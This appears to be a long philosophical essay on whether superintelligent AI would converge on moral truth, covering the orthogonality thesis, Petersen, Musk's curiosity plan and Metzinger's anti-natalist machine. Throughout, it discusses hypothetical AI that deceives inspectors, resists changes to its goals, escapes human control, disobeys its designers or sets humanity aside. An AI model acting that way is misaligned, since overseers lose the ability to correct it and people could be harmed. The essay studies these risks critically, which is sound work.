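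Suppose two systems each answer 950 of 1,000 checkable questions correctly. Both judge moral theories by their simplicity and their fit with intuitions about particular cases. System C gives 70% of the weight to fit and 30% to simplicity, while System P does the reverse. This difference hardly affects their answers about chemistry or next year's harvest, because the data outweigh both considerations. In population ethics, both systems give totalism 9 out of 10 for simplicity but only 4 for fit, because it implies that the large world is better than the small one. Both give the critical-level theory 6 for simplicity and 8 for fit.

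| Theory | Simplicity | Fit with cases | System C's total | System P's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totalism | 9 | 4 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Critical-level theory | 6 | 8 | 7.4 | 6.6 |

System C adopts the critical-level theory and concludes that the small world is better, while System P adopts totalism and concludes that the large world is better. They have equally good records and agree about the merits of both theories, so the competition gives us no reason to believe one system over the other.

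If System P had answered 958 questions correctly, the difference in their records wouldn't help much, because it could easily be due to chance. Even a large difference might only mean that System P was better at chemistry. The verdict on the two theories depends on whether intuitions about cases deserve more or less than about 43% of the weight, and none of the 1,000 questions was about that.

We could add questions where intuition and simplicity conflict but the answer later becomes known. An experienced nurse might feel that a patient is getting worse when a simple formula indicates otherwise, and within a day or two she will know whether she was right. If the systems that gave weight to such feelings did better, that would be some evidence for trusting intuitions. But the nurse's intuitions are good because she has seen what happened to hundreds of earlier patients. Nobody has ever learned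 how a judgement about the large world turned out, so the right weight for her intuitions may be wrong for moral ones. Bentham's Bulldog recognises that good reasoning about unverifiable questions may differ from good reasoning about the rest. He answers that if even this method fails, it is hard to see how people could ever be assured that the machines were right. He may be right about that, but the lack of a better method isn't a reason to trust the system that does best on the test.

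He also suggests blending the views of several of the best systems, so that one system's peculiarities don't decide everything. This can work when a compromise is available. A world of 1,000 billion people at 30 each would have a higher total than the large world, and everyone in it would be well above the critical-level theorist's threshold of 5, so both systems would rank it above both the small world and the large one. If the small and large worlds were the only options, no compromise would be available, and somebody would have to decide which system to follow.

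## Differing values and moral truth

Systems C and P disagreed about population ethics because they weighed intuition and simplicity differently, but both were trying to work out which world was better. Two systems can also disagree because they want different things. In the comments on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a reader imagines a dispute about a river. People in a valley want it to keep its natural course, while people in a dry region want to dam it for water. Their representatives could agree about how much water the dam would hold, what it would do to the valley and how strongly everyone feels, and still disagree about whether to build it, without either having made a mistake that greater intelligence could correct.

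If ethics is like this, premise 4 does not hold there, because two flawless superintelligences could agree on every fact and still want different things done. Whether ethics is like this depends on two old philosophical questions.

### Two questions

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, compares their view with mathematics. If a proof is correct, people, extraterrestrials and machines will all reach the same theorem, and if moral truths are real in the same sense, there is a decent chance they will all discover them too. Other philosophers think that moral claims depend on the attitudes of people or groups, or that none of them is true.

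A separate question is whether moral reasoning motivates every rational agent, whatever that agent wanted beforehand. Suppose a woman becomes convinced that she ought to give away half her income. Some philosophers think that if she is rational, she must feel at least some motivation to do it. Others think she could accept the conclusion and not care.

Either answer to one question is compatible with either answer to the other. For example, some followers of Kant deny that moral principles are facts to be discovered, but think that anyone who acts for reasons is already committed to them.

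| Are there moral truths independent of attitudes? | Does moral reasoning move every rational agent? | What a superintelligence would believe | What it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The moral truths, if it can find them | Act on them, whatever its designers wanted |
| Yes | No | The moral truths, if it can find them | Whatever serves its own goals |
| No | Yes | That being a rational agent commits it to certain principles | Follow those principles |
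| No | No | The facts about what people value and why | Whatever serves its own goals |

Suppose a superintelligence runs a mine and its final goal, the one it pursues for its own sake, is profit. It works out that it could save a billion dollars by letting waste into a village's water, and that nobody would find out.

If there are moral truths and they motivate every rational agent, a superintelligence will see that poisoning a village is wrong and refuse, even if its owners order it to go ahead. But if those truths don't motivate every rational agent, it could know as well as any philosopher that poisoning people is wrong and still do it.

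If there are no such truths but reason commits every agent to certain principles, it might see that it can't consistently treat its own purposes as important and the villagers' as worthless. It would then refrain without having discovered any moral fact. If there are no such truths and reason doesn't commit every agent to any principles, it will still know that the villagers want clean water and that nearly everyone would condemn it, but it will treat these as facts about people that matter only if they affect profits.

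So intelligence makes the machine behave well only if moral reasoning motivates every rational agent. Otherwise its behaviour depends on the goals people gave it. A machine that cared about the villagers from the start would protect them even if there were no moral truths.

*Meta-ethics and AI* (Lu, 2026) similarly separates a machine's moral abilities. Lu would say that a machine has an ethics of its own only if it can work out which moral principles it should follow, intend to act on them, and revise them when it finds inconsistencies. The machine that knowingly poisons the village can work out which principles it should follow but does not intend to act on them.

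Lu also argues that many familiar theories about the nature of ethics centre on humans and may need substantial revision before they apply to machines. Suppose "wrong" means roughly "what people would condemn after careful reflection". A machine could then use the word correctly and have no more reason to avoid wrongdoing than a tourist has to adopt every local custom. If the machine had its own ethics, its word for "wrong" might mean something else, and it could appear to disagree with its owners about a moral fact when they were talking about different things.

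### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named the orthogonality thesis, the view that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. One of his examples is a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which makes the thesis easier to believe. A chess program that searches for the best move could search equally well for the worst one if somebody reversed its scoring. Planning in general seems to work the same way, since the methods for reaching a goal don't depend on whether the goal is good.

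Bostrom's orthogonality thesis has exceptions, which is why he qualifies it with "more or less". A very simple system might not have enough memory to represent a complicated goal, and a machine with a strong desire to become less intelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis also concerns what is possible, so it doesn't imply that strange goals are likely or that people could easily give a machine any goal they chose. In 2012, Bostrom thought simple goals would be easier to build than human-like ones. This is less obvious now that developers train models on human writing, since getting a system to talk sensibly about fairness is much easier than defining fairness in code. But a system that can talk about fairness may still have some other goal.

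Bostrom connects the orthogonality thesis with Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. A reader of one essay on the subject gives an example. If you want a glass of gin and learn that the glass in front of you holds petrol, you stop wanting to drink it. The new belief changed what you wanted, but only because you already wanted gin and didn't want to be poisoned. If all changes of desire are like this, a machine that learns a moral truth won't care about it unless it already has some relevant desire. This removes one possible objection to the thesis, that enough intelligence would lead to moral beliefs, which would lead to moral motives.

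The thesis could still be true if Hume were wrong. The mining machine might be somewhat motivated by its belief that poisoning is wrong, but have a stronger desire for profit. It might be extremely intelligent and never form the belief. Or it might work so differently from a human mind that it had nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires, so a theory about how they interact wouldn't apply.

For similar reasons, the thesis is compatible with moral realism, even the version in which anyone who fully understands a moral truth must act on it. In an example Bostrom borrows from Derek Parfit, a man cares normally about his future pain, except that he doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom is willing to accept that, but points out that the man could still be excellent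 at getting what he wants. A machine might likewise lack whatever faculty people need to understand moral truths and still plan better than anyone.

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, doubts that the man could plan well. He uses the philosopher Sharon Street's version of the case, in which a woman called Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. She knows that on Tuesday she will be horrified and try to cancel, so she must plot against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen concludes that because her goals keep changing, she is a poor planner by Bostrom's own standards.

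This is a good point about Hortense, but it doesn't apply to most bad goals. A machine that wants profit on Monday will still want it on Tuesday, so it has no need to plot against itself. To refute the orthogonality thesis, a realist would have to show that anything that can plan extremely well must also understand moral truths and be moved by them.

The usual definition of superintelligence, though, is broader than Bostrom's definition of intelligence because it includes moral philosophy. If people can understand moral truths, a superintelligence probably could as well. Whether it behaved well would then depend on its goals and on whether understanding moral truths motivates a being to act on them. Kant thought it does, but Chalmers tentatively doubts it.

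### Petersen's route from goals to ethics

Petersen accepts much of what Bostrom says but argues that a superintelligence is more likely to be ethical than Bostrom allows. His argument begins with the difficulty of stating a goal. If a company wants a machine to make as many paperclips as possible, it is unclear whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that snap when used. Programmers couldn't answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal was.

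This raises a puzzle about how anything can learn a final goal. If the machine changes its goal for a reason, that reason seems to have been its real goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and it hasn't learned anything. Petersen answers that the machine can aim for coherence by adjusting its beliefs and partly formed goals until they fit together. He thinks people do something like this. When Scrooge comes to value warmth over money, we think his values have both changed and improved.

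From there the argument goes as follows:

1. A coherent planner has to expect its later self to share its goals, or else it is in Hortense's position.
2. A machine can copy itself, merge with other systems and rewrite its own code, so there is no sharp line between its later self and a separate successor. It has to treat their goals as continuous with its own.
3. There is no sharp line in the other direction either. The machine's goals continue those of its designers, so it should take into account why they wanted paperclips, and it will aim to make useful ones.
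4. The designers' goals grew out of other people's in the same way, so the machine should consider everyone's goals.
5. Working out one's own goals by making everyone's fit together is roughly what ethical reasoning is.

Petersen appeals to the facts about copying so that his argument doesn't rest on coherence alone. Christine Korsgaard, following Kant, argues that being a consistent agent is enough to make someone ethical. Allan Gibbard replied that there could be a perfectly coherent Caligula, who wants as much suffering in the world as possible and plans accordingly. Petersen regards Korsgaard's claim as highly controversial and tries not to depend on it.

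The weakest step seems to be the one from the machine to its designers. A machine might need to know why they wanted paperclips in order to work out what they meant, but it could know this without sharing their wishes. A woman may understand that her parents raised her to take over the farm and still become a violinist, and her life isn't incoherent just because her goals grew out of theirs.

There is also more than one way to make everyone's goals fit together. A Caligula with coherent goals could take a keen interest in other people's goals in order to frustrate them. Even a well-meaning machine would have to decide how much weight to give each goal when they conflict, and coherence doesn't determine those weights.

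Petersen himself points out an exception. If programmers could specify a paperclip exactly, with a fixed alloy, shape and size, the machine might have nothing left to learn, and people would be in serious trouble. He gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. That is roughly the chance that six independent claims are all true if each has an 82% chance of being true.

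Petersen's conclusion doesn't contradict the orthogonality thesis, since a sand-counting superintelligence could be possible but unlikely. He was also right that developers wouldn't write complex goals line by line. Today they shape a model's behaviour through training. But in training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers from outside, which is quite different from a machine reasoning its way to better goals.

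### Two notions of intelligence

Arguments for catastrophic risk from AI often combine two claims: that a superintelligence might escape human control, and that it could have almost any goal (the orthogonality thesis). The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that these claims use "intelligence" in different senses. They think the first requires general intelligence, which in people includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing, while the second requires only skill at reaching goals, whatever they are. If the senses differ, the two claims don't combine into an argument. If both claims use the general sense, we can't simply assume that a superintelligence would keep a pointless goal.

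One reply is that a machine could escape control through instrumental skill alone. I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires only that machines become better than people at designing machines. Chalmers stipulates in his version that intelligence is measured entirely by behaviour. The mining machine could design better chips, deceive inspectors and find flaws in security software without ever asking whether profit is worth having. Bostrom defends his narrow definition similarly. He wants to predict what systems will do, and a system that fails every moral standard can still be powerful.

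Another reply is that the machine would ask whether its goal was worth pursuing, but would have to judge the answer by some standard. If its only standard is profit, it will conclude that profit is worth pursuing. It will also resist any change to its goal, because a future version that cared less about profit would make less of it. Bostrom thinks most agents would have this reason to protect their final goals, though he lists exceptions. For example, a machine might give itself the goal of keeping its promises so that others would trust it enough to trade with it.

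A defender of Müller and Cannon could say that this reply assumes what it is supposed to prove. Perhaps a machine with general intelligence would consider whether it has good reason to pursue profit, and conclude that it doesn't. This is the Kantian view, on which moral reasoning moves every rational agent, so we can't settle the objection without deciding whether that view is right. But people can lose control of a machine even if it never reflects on its goals, so the risk doesn't depend on whether the Kantians are right.

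### True values that are bad for people

Even if moral truths exist and move every rational agent, they might not favour people. *What might superintelligences value?*, by the philosopher Tim Mulgan (Oxford University Press), describes one way this could happen. Any rational agent wants knowledge, because knowledge helps it achieve its other goals. A superintelligence that tried to understand the universe completely might discover a God, or some purpose for which the universe exists, and this discovery might change the desires of every rational agent that made it. If people were irrelevant to that purpose, a machine built to look after us could reluctantly set us aside to pursue something more important.

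Mulgan adds that trying to build a friendly machine could make things worse. He thinks a superintelligence can reliably benefit us only if it understands first-hand what it is like to suffer, to fail or to be close to someone. That understanding would make it a full rational agent, which would be drawn to the true values if Kant was right. Those values might imply that humans don't matter, which a cruder machine would never discover. The need for first-hand understanding is open to doubt, because people who can't feel pain can still become good doctors. But he is right that "true" and "good for humans" don't mean the same thing.

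Acting on the moral truth could be bad for humans even if the universe has no purpose. If totalism is the true theory of population ethics, the best use of the Earth's resources might be to run vast numbers of happy digital minds, and keeping people alive might be a waste of energy. In that case, a superintelligence that acted on the truth would replace us.

Sekatskaya draws a related conclusion about control. If there are moral truths and a machine is a genuine moral agent, it will follow those truths rather than the values its designers gave it. Where the two conflict, it will have a duty to disobey its designers. She thinks they may well conflict over the machine's own moral status, because designers who treat it as a mere tool may be wrong. But she doesn't assume that the machine would always do its duty, since a free agent can recognise a moral law and still break it, which isn't possible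 with a physical law.

A person who hopes moral truth will protect humanity needs four things to hold. Suppose she gives a 60% chance to moral truths existing, 80% to a superintelligence finding them if they exist, 50% to it being motivated by them, and 70% to them requiring it to treat people well. The chance of all four is about 17%. These numbers are only illustrative, and people might be safe for other reasons, such as the machine having been given good goals.

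Sekatskaya also considers how machines could come to share human morality even if there are no independent moral truths. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies because both had to move quickly through water. In the same way, any species that lives in groups is likely to develop a rule against killing its own members, since groups without one tend not to last. Machines that needed to cooperate might adopt similar rules, or keep the ones they learned from human writing.

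This gives some reason to expect agreement even if moral realism is false, but only as long as the machines still need their partners. Two superintelligences might agree to keep their promises to each other and make none to us. A machine that controlled its own servers could also delete its moral sense, which no person can do. Sekatskaya asks why it wouldn't, if it became better off without one.

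### The Axiom of Rational Convergence

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject any expectation of agreement. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, but they present the views as their own. They think much work on AI safety depends on what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. According to this axiom, rational agents with enough time, information and reasoning ability, and without bias or coercion, would end up with a single correct set of beliefs, values or plans.

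They call the Axiom of Rational Convergence an axiom because they think people can accept or reject it, as mathematicians can with Euclid's assumption about parallel lines. Euclid's assumption gives the geometry of a flat surface, and other assumptions give the geometry of curved ones. Similarly, someone who rejects the axiom can still have a theory of AI safety, but it will treat lasting disagreement as normal.

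Leibo and colleagues' main evidence is that many disagreements persist even when people have more education, information or time to think. Some cultures consider it fair to share equally, and others according to need, effort or rank. Societies whose members disagree about such things stay together through courts, legislatures and habits of compromise. The researchers therefore want many kinds of AI system, each suited to the community that uses it, and no single system with enough power to impose its own view. They also fear that anyone who claims to have found the one true set of values will end up coercing everyone else.

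Leibo and colleagues don't assume that people will converge even on facts, though most people who doubt that values converge still expect agreement there. They point out that communities have different standards for what makes a claim convincing, such as experiments, deduction, scripture or the word of elders, and they regard these standards as cultural norms like any others. People also depend on practices without understanding how they work, and often can't tell their important rules from their arbitrary ones.

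The strongest reply is that acting on a belief has consequences that don't depend on how people judge evidence. Some peoples soak and cook bitter cassava for days before eating it. This removes cyanide, though traditionally they knew nothing about cyanide and nobody had reasoned out the practice. Anyone who eats the root without preparing it risks being poisoned, whether they trust elders or laboratories. Results like this test every standard of evidence, and the theorems about shared data show how such results can move reasoners who started far apart toward agreement.

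Leibo and colleagues also rely on some agreement about facts. They cite research on how culture evolves to support their view, and they answer the charge of relativism by saying that people can rigorously study which institutions keep the peace. They also distinguish disagreements that better information might resolve from those that come from incompatible values, which brings back much of the difference between facts and opinions that they had rejected. They could reply that they treat disagreement as permanent only because this works better in practice. That would be a sensible way to design institutions, but it gives no reason to think that two superintelligences would disagree about cyanide.

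Their challenge is much stronger for values. Supporters of the axiom can say that the disagreements we see among people don't refute it, because nobody has ever reasoned under ideal conditions, but for the same reason no agreement we have seen confirms it. Some moral disagreements would probably disappear if people had the facts. In another comment on Astral Codex Ten, the blog's author, psychiatrist Scott Alexander, suggests that Dostoevsky might have been less antisemitic if he had known that there was no Jewish conspiracy. Knowing the facts wouldn't settle the dispute about the river, and nobody knows how many moral disagreements it would settle.

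### Would a truth-seeking AI value people?

Elon Musk shares the worry that anyone who programs morality into an AI has to decide whose morality to use, and he proposes giving it a different goal. The Decoder (2023) reports that in April 2023 he said he was working on "TruthGPT", an AI that would try to understand the nature of the universe. He thought it would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, just as we don't wipe out chimpanzees, because people are an interesting part of the universe. That July, after announcing his company xAI, he said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", according to Fortune (2023).

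He gave a fuller version of the argument in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that an AI has to exist to understand the universe, so one with that goal will want intelligence to survive and spread. If it is curious about everything, it will also want to see where humanity goes next, because a future with people is more interesting than one with only rocks. In his view, killing everyone would free resources for only a tiny increase in the number of robots, and the AI would lose the information that humanity provides.

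Musk says these are probabilities, not guarantees, and that trying is better than not trying. He doesn't expect people to stay in charge of machines vastly more intelligent than they are.

He imagines a machine whose one final goal is understanding, and claims that keeping people around is a good means to that goal. His argument doesn't depend on moral truths or on Kant, and it is compatible with the orthogonality thesis. But it works only if keeping people around really is a good means and developers can give a machine that goal.

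Critics object that Musk compares humanity with the wrong alternatives when he argues that people are a good means for an AI to learn. An AI trying to learn as much as possible would consider everything it could do with the same matter and energy, not just people and rocks, and choose the best option. Patel suggested that it could turn us into something more interesting. When Musk replied that many copies of the same robot would be dull, Patel pointed out that the AI could make a million different kinds. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, makes the same objection and adds that the easiest way for the AI to find out where humanity will go could be to prevent it from developing any further.

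The most detailed criticism is Scott Alexander's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He observes that scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that their curiosity usually harms the flies. A curious AI might make half of humanity flourish and the other half suffer as a control group. It might scan everyone, run simulations that use fewer resources, and dispose of the originals. Even if it let people flourish, it would eventually learn most of what it could from that and move on. If Anyone Builds It's *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* makes the general point that free and healthy people aren't an efficient way to produce truths.

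The best defence of Musk is probably that humanity would be hard to replace. If an AI destroyed humanity and later thought of a new question about it, perhaps no simulation built from old data could answer it. A careful investigator would keep the original, as a museum does, but a museum needs only a few specimens. Chimpanzees survive partly because people set aside protected areas for them, but as Patel said, people who study the universe aren't trying to help chimpanzees spread. So the argument gives the AI some reason to keep some people alive, but very little reason to give them good lives.

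It is also doubtful that developers could give a machine this goal. Alexander imagines rewarding an AI whenever it acts curious, until it is uncovering Mayan cities and sending probes to Neptune's moons. The AI may have learned to love discovery, or it may want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and emptying the solar system would make that much easier. If it has learned to seek out complexity, it may prefer random noise to people, because noise is more complex by some mathematical definitions. All these goals could produce the same behaviour in training, just as different rules can produce the sequence 2, 4, 8.

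Musk answered that reality will test the machine, since a badly designed rocket blows up. That is a good test of its beliefs about rockets. Patel replied that a machine could be right about physics and still lie to people about what it was doing. He also mentioned scientists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, who discovered new physics under governments that nobody would want to make more powerful. Musk said that physicists trapped in such a system don't necessarily believe in it. Even if that is true, they still did good physics for those governments.

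*Maximal curiousity is not useful*, a forum post, distinguishes between valuing truth because it helps you get other things, as most people do, and valuing it for its own sake, as a child who loves dinosaurs does when learning about them. Musk's argument requires the second kind of interest in truth, which rocket tests can't establish because they reward the first kind. Every good planner has the first kind, including the machine that poisons the village.

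A machine that valued truth for its own sake might also look for moral truths. If any exist, it could find them, but it would act on them only if knowing them was enough to motivate it or if it already wanted to do what was right. Alexander hopes that AI will one day be a superb moral reasoner, able to notice contradictions in its principles as people did when they came to reject slavery. For now, he prefers machines that follow orders. Someone can tell an obedient machine to be as curious as possible, and tell it to stop if it starts dissecting people, but a machine built only to be curious might not obey.

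## A test case: the machine that concludes people should not exist

In a 2017 thought experiment, Metzinger imagines a machine that looks for contradictions in people's values, much as Alexander hopes an AI will one day look for them in its own values. The machine concludes that people should die out, which almost nobody can accept. Metzinger calls the thought experiment Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism, after the view that people shouldn't bring new people into existence. It is the most extreme form of Mabrok and Bentham's Bulldog's argument, because the whole human species shares the bias and the truth people miss is about whether they should exist at all.

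### The scenario

People have built a superintelligence that surpasses them in every field, including ethics, and they accept it as an authority. It is altruistic and respects the values they gave it, so the usual worry about a machine with the wrong goals doesn't arise. After studying people and animals, it comes to hold four things:

1. Conscious beings on Earth suffer far more than they realise, and hardly any of them has a life in which the good outweighs the bad.
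2. Suffering is more than the reverse of joy. It is more urgent, so preventing it matters more than creating happiness.
3. Nobody can suffer from not existing.
4. People can't accept what follows from this because evolution has given them an "existence bias", a drive to go on existing at almost any cost, even when reason is against it.

The machine concludes that it would be best if no more self-conscious beings came into existence on Earth.

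Metzinger claims only that people can describe such a machine without contradiction. He doesn't predict that it will exist or give it a probability. He imagines a peaceful ending, since anti-natalists generally want people to stop having children, not to kill anyone, but he expects that people would declare war on the machine. His argument doesn't assume moral realism. He thinks there are no moral facts for the machine to discover, so it tries to make people's existing moral intuitions consistent and to work out what is in their interest.

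### How much suffering there is

Greater intelligence would help most in assessing the claim that suffering predominates. People forget most of what they feel, and they may remember the rest too fondly. *Suffering* (Metzinger, 2016) describes a small attempt to get around these memory problems. A server texted advanced philosophy students at ten random times a day for a week. Each time, they decided whether they would take the moment just before the text into an afterlife made up only of moments they had chosen. They chose about 31% of the moments. In a second study, which asked only whether they would like to relive the moment, the figure was about 28%.

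Metzinger says that the students weren't a representative sample and that the data aren't significant. They chose 11.8 moments on average, so they seem to have rated only about 38 of the 70. The question also didn't distinguish misery from boredom, since few people would want to relive ten minutes at a bus stop even if they hadn't suffered there.

A superintelligence could do much better than this. It might track how millions of people feel from minute to minute and find that they do overrate their lives. Animals would be harder to assess, since nobody knows how to check whether a mayfly suffers.

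Metzinger concedes that the claim about suffering might be false, and that people might be able to make it false through meditation, new drugs or changes to their brains. The superintelligence could help them. This seriously weakens the machine's conclusion, because the more capable the machine is, the less likely it seems that ending births is the best it can do. Metzinger points out that wild animals would still suffer even if every person became a vegan Buddha, but that would also be true if people died out, unless the machine eliminated the animals too.

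### Weighing suffering against joy

Even a complete record of everyone's feelings wouldn't be enough for a machine to work out whether their lives were good on balance, because somebody has to decide how much joy makes up for how much suffering. If a life contains 50 units of joy and 20 of suffering, the balance is 30 when they count equally but −10 when suffering counts triple. Metzinger leaves open whether his machine would give suffering extra weight or absolute priority, meaning that no amount of joy could compensate for it.

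The machine bases its priority for suffering partly on an intuition that most people share, that it is more urgent to help someone in pain than to make a happy person happier. For example, it is more urgent to treat one child's broken leg than to take another child to the seaside. But both children already exist, and it doesn't follow that it would be wrong to have a child who will break her leg once and go to the seaside every summer. The machine extends the intuition to decisions about whether to create someone, and people who share the intuition could reasonably reject that step.

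### Whether non-existence harms anyone

Humans can see without a superintelligence's help that people who never exist can't suffer from not existing. Such people can't benefit from it either, so it is odd for the machine to conclude that non-existence is in the interest of future beings.

The philosopher David Benatar avoids this problem with an argument that does not depend on whether suffering predominates. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) summarises it. Benatar holds that if a person exists, her pleasures are good and her pains are bad. If she never exists, the absence of pain is good, but the absence of pleasure is merely not bad. Non-existence therefore has an advantage and no disadvantage, even for someone who would have had ninety happy years and one headache. Most people would reject at least one of these judgements, and no experiment could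 show that they were wrong.

Torres also imagines a superintelligence that convinces everybody of Benatar's view, so that nobody has children and humanity dies out over 120 years. Torres mostly holds that extinction is bad only if it makes people suffer or cuts their lives short, so he sees nothing bad in this case if the machine uses good arguments and no coercion. Henry Sidgwick, who wanted the greatest total happiness, thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Benatar would presumably welcome it. All three could accept that non-existence harms no one who never exists, a claim that might make it permissible for people to die out but doesn't give them a reason to.

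### The diagnosis of existence bias

Metzinger's existence bias combines a belief that life is better than it is with a wish to go on existing. The machine could check the belief by comparing people's memories with a record of what they felt, but there is nothing to check the wish against. Wanting to go on existing is also not quite the same as wanting humanity to continue, which is the wish that the machine's conclusion conflicts with. Many people who would fight hard for their own lives choose not to have children. Metzinger thinks the bias extends to protecting life in general, but he gives less support for that further claim.

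He argues that people wish to live because evolution favoured creatures that kept themselves alive. This is probably right, but evolution gave people their horror of pain for much the same reason. If that origin discredits the wish to live, it would seem to discredit the urgency of suffering too, which the machine relies on.

A machine with no wish to live would not necessarily be neutral either. Psychologists use "existence bias" to mean something different, the tendency to judge things good because they are common. *Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* reports two studies in which people who resist change seemed to have this tendency, while people who accept change had the opposite bias and rated common or long-standing things lower. Similarly, a machine that doesn't care about living isn't an especially fair judge of whether life is worth living, any more than someone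 with no sense of taste is of restaurants.

Metzinger says that a fully rational superintelligence would have no trouble ending its own existence if it saw good reasons to, but it would often have good reasons not to. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) lists self-preservation among the aims that help with almost any goal. A machine that wanted to minimise suffering would want to survive for as long as there was suffering left to prevent. People can also have reasons like this without being biased, as when a mother wants to live partly so that she can bring up her children.

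### How the designers' instructions settle the answer

In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment* (2017), Gloor thinks there is a good case for putting the reduction of suffering first, and that existence bias is a useful idea. But he objects that the scenario leaves out what the machine's designers told it to do. There is no single correct way to teach a machine ethics, so the designers would have to choose one, and their choice could determine whether the machine opposes new lives.

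| What the machine takes people's values to be | How it treats their wish to live | Its verdict on new lives |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever they choose in practice | As one of their values | In favour, if people keep choosing to have children |
| How they feel from moment to moment | As irrelevant | Depends on the weight it gives to suffering |
| What they would want if they were better informed and more consistent | As a value or as a bias | Could go either way |

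A machine that followed the first rule could never find that people were biased, because it would treat everything they did as evidence of what they wanted. Gloor objects that judging lives only by how they feel leaves out people's goals and whatever gives their lives meaning.

The third rule, value extrapolation, is incomplete because people's judgements conflict and there are many ways to make them consistent. Suppose a woman thinks it is wrong to start a life that will contain serious suffering, but also thinks it was good that her own life started, although it has contained serious suffering. The machine could reject her judgement about her own life as existence bias, or reject the general principle as an overgeneralisation. She may have no view about which to give up, so the designers have to supply a rule for choosing.

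A moral realist could answer that one of these resolutions is correct whatever the woman or the designers think. Metzinger can't give this answer, because he denies that there are moral facts. His scenario therefore requires fewer assumptions, but Gloor's objection is harder for him to answer.

### Leaving the question open or ruling the answer out

Gloor argues that this creates a dilemma for anyone who might one day instruct such a machine. They could leave the inquiry open, so that it might lead to the conclusion that people's wish to continue existing is a bias. One reason to do so is that people have often had serious moral blind spots. But if there are no moral facts to keep the inquiry on course, its results might count as progress by its own standards yet have nothing to do with what people meant by ethics.

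Alternatively, they could rule the conclusion out in advance by making continued existence a fixed axiom in the machine's reasoning. This would protect them from that kind of drift, but if they were mistaken, they could never find out from the machine. Any society could use the same method to protect whatever it was least willing to give up, as a society of slaveholders could have done with slavery.

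Gloor doesn't pick a side, and says the skill lies in giving the machine the right amount of guidance. He thinks people might accept an open inquiry if the machine could eventually persuade them by argument, without tricks. If it couldn't, they would have to decide whether they trusted their original instructions more than their own beliefs.

He would rather aim for a future that people with many different values could support. That probably excludes universal anti-natalism, but it could be a future where technology abolishes suffering. Häggström describes a similar bargain that Bostrom considered, in which people would keep the Milky Way and give up the other galaxies if morality required turning all available matter into whatever feels the most pleasure. A bargain like this lets people avoid deciding whether their wish to live is a bias, but only while there is enough room for everybody.

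### When a preference is a bias

A bias is easier to recognise in charitable giving. Suppose a woman gives $50 to an appeal to save 20 children, and would have given the same $50 to save 2,000. She cares about the other 1,980 but can't picture them. Torres observes that the difference between 3 deaths and 4 feels much bigger than the difference between 1,984,723 and 1,984,724, and suggests breaking large numbers into smaller ones. If somebody describes the 2,000 children as a hundred groups of 20, she may well say she ought to give more. Her original reaction was a bias because it made her act against something she cared about, and she can see this for herself. If she had only wanted to do her fair share, giving $50 in both cases might not have been a mistake.

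The same test gives a less clear result for the wish to live. Suppose a man sees an accurate record of his life that shows more pain than pleasure. If all he wants is more pleasure than pain, his wish to go on is a bias. But he may want to go on because he cares about his daughter and the book he is writing. Metzinger's students gave similar replies when they saw their low scores, such as that a doctoral dissertation adds more meaning to life than passing feelings do, or that only the best experiences make a life good. Metzinger suggests that they were explaining the results away. Some of them may have been, but these are also opinions about what makes a life good, and a survey by text message can't refute them.

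Samuel Scheffler, whom Torres quotes, argues that valuing something is closely connected with wanting it to last. If he is right, people who value friendship and music will naturally want there to be future people who have them. A machine that treated this wish as a bias and removed it would remove part of what it is to value those things.

Some people might also side with humanity out of loyalty. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) discusses an imaginary invasion by a more advanced species and quotes the philosopher Bernard Williams on the only question that would be left: "Which side are you on?" Williams didn't think favouring humans was a prejudice like racism. He also didn't think it excused cruelty to animals, according to the lecture notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*. Someone who shares his view could reject the machine's conclusion without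 claiming it had made an error.

But asking people what they care about can fail, because a strong enough bias could keep them from ever admitting that they have it, as when a gambler insists that he enjoys losing. A superintelligence couldn't find out just by watching what people do either, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat a person as a set of goals plus a way of turning goals into actions, which includes all her biases. Suppose a sick woman keeps accepting painful treatment. She would do exactly the same things whether she wanted to live and acted sensibly, or wanted to die and always did the opposite of what would achieve that.

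A preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the second explanation, absurd as it sounds. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that reversing both the goals and the way of acting on them makes an explanation hardly any more complicated, at least in any reasonable programming language. More observation wouldn't help, because they already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. To choose between the explanations, the observer needs what they call normative assumptions, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions, and a machine would have to acquire them too. Metzinger's machine could also study people's brains, but it would still need some assumption to classify one circuit as a goal and another as a fault.

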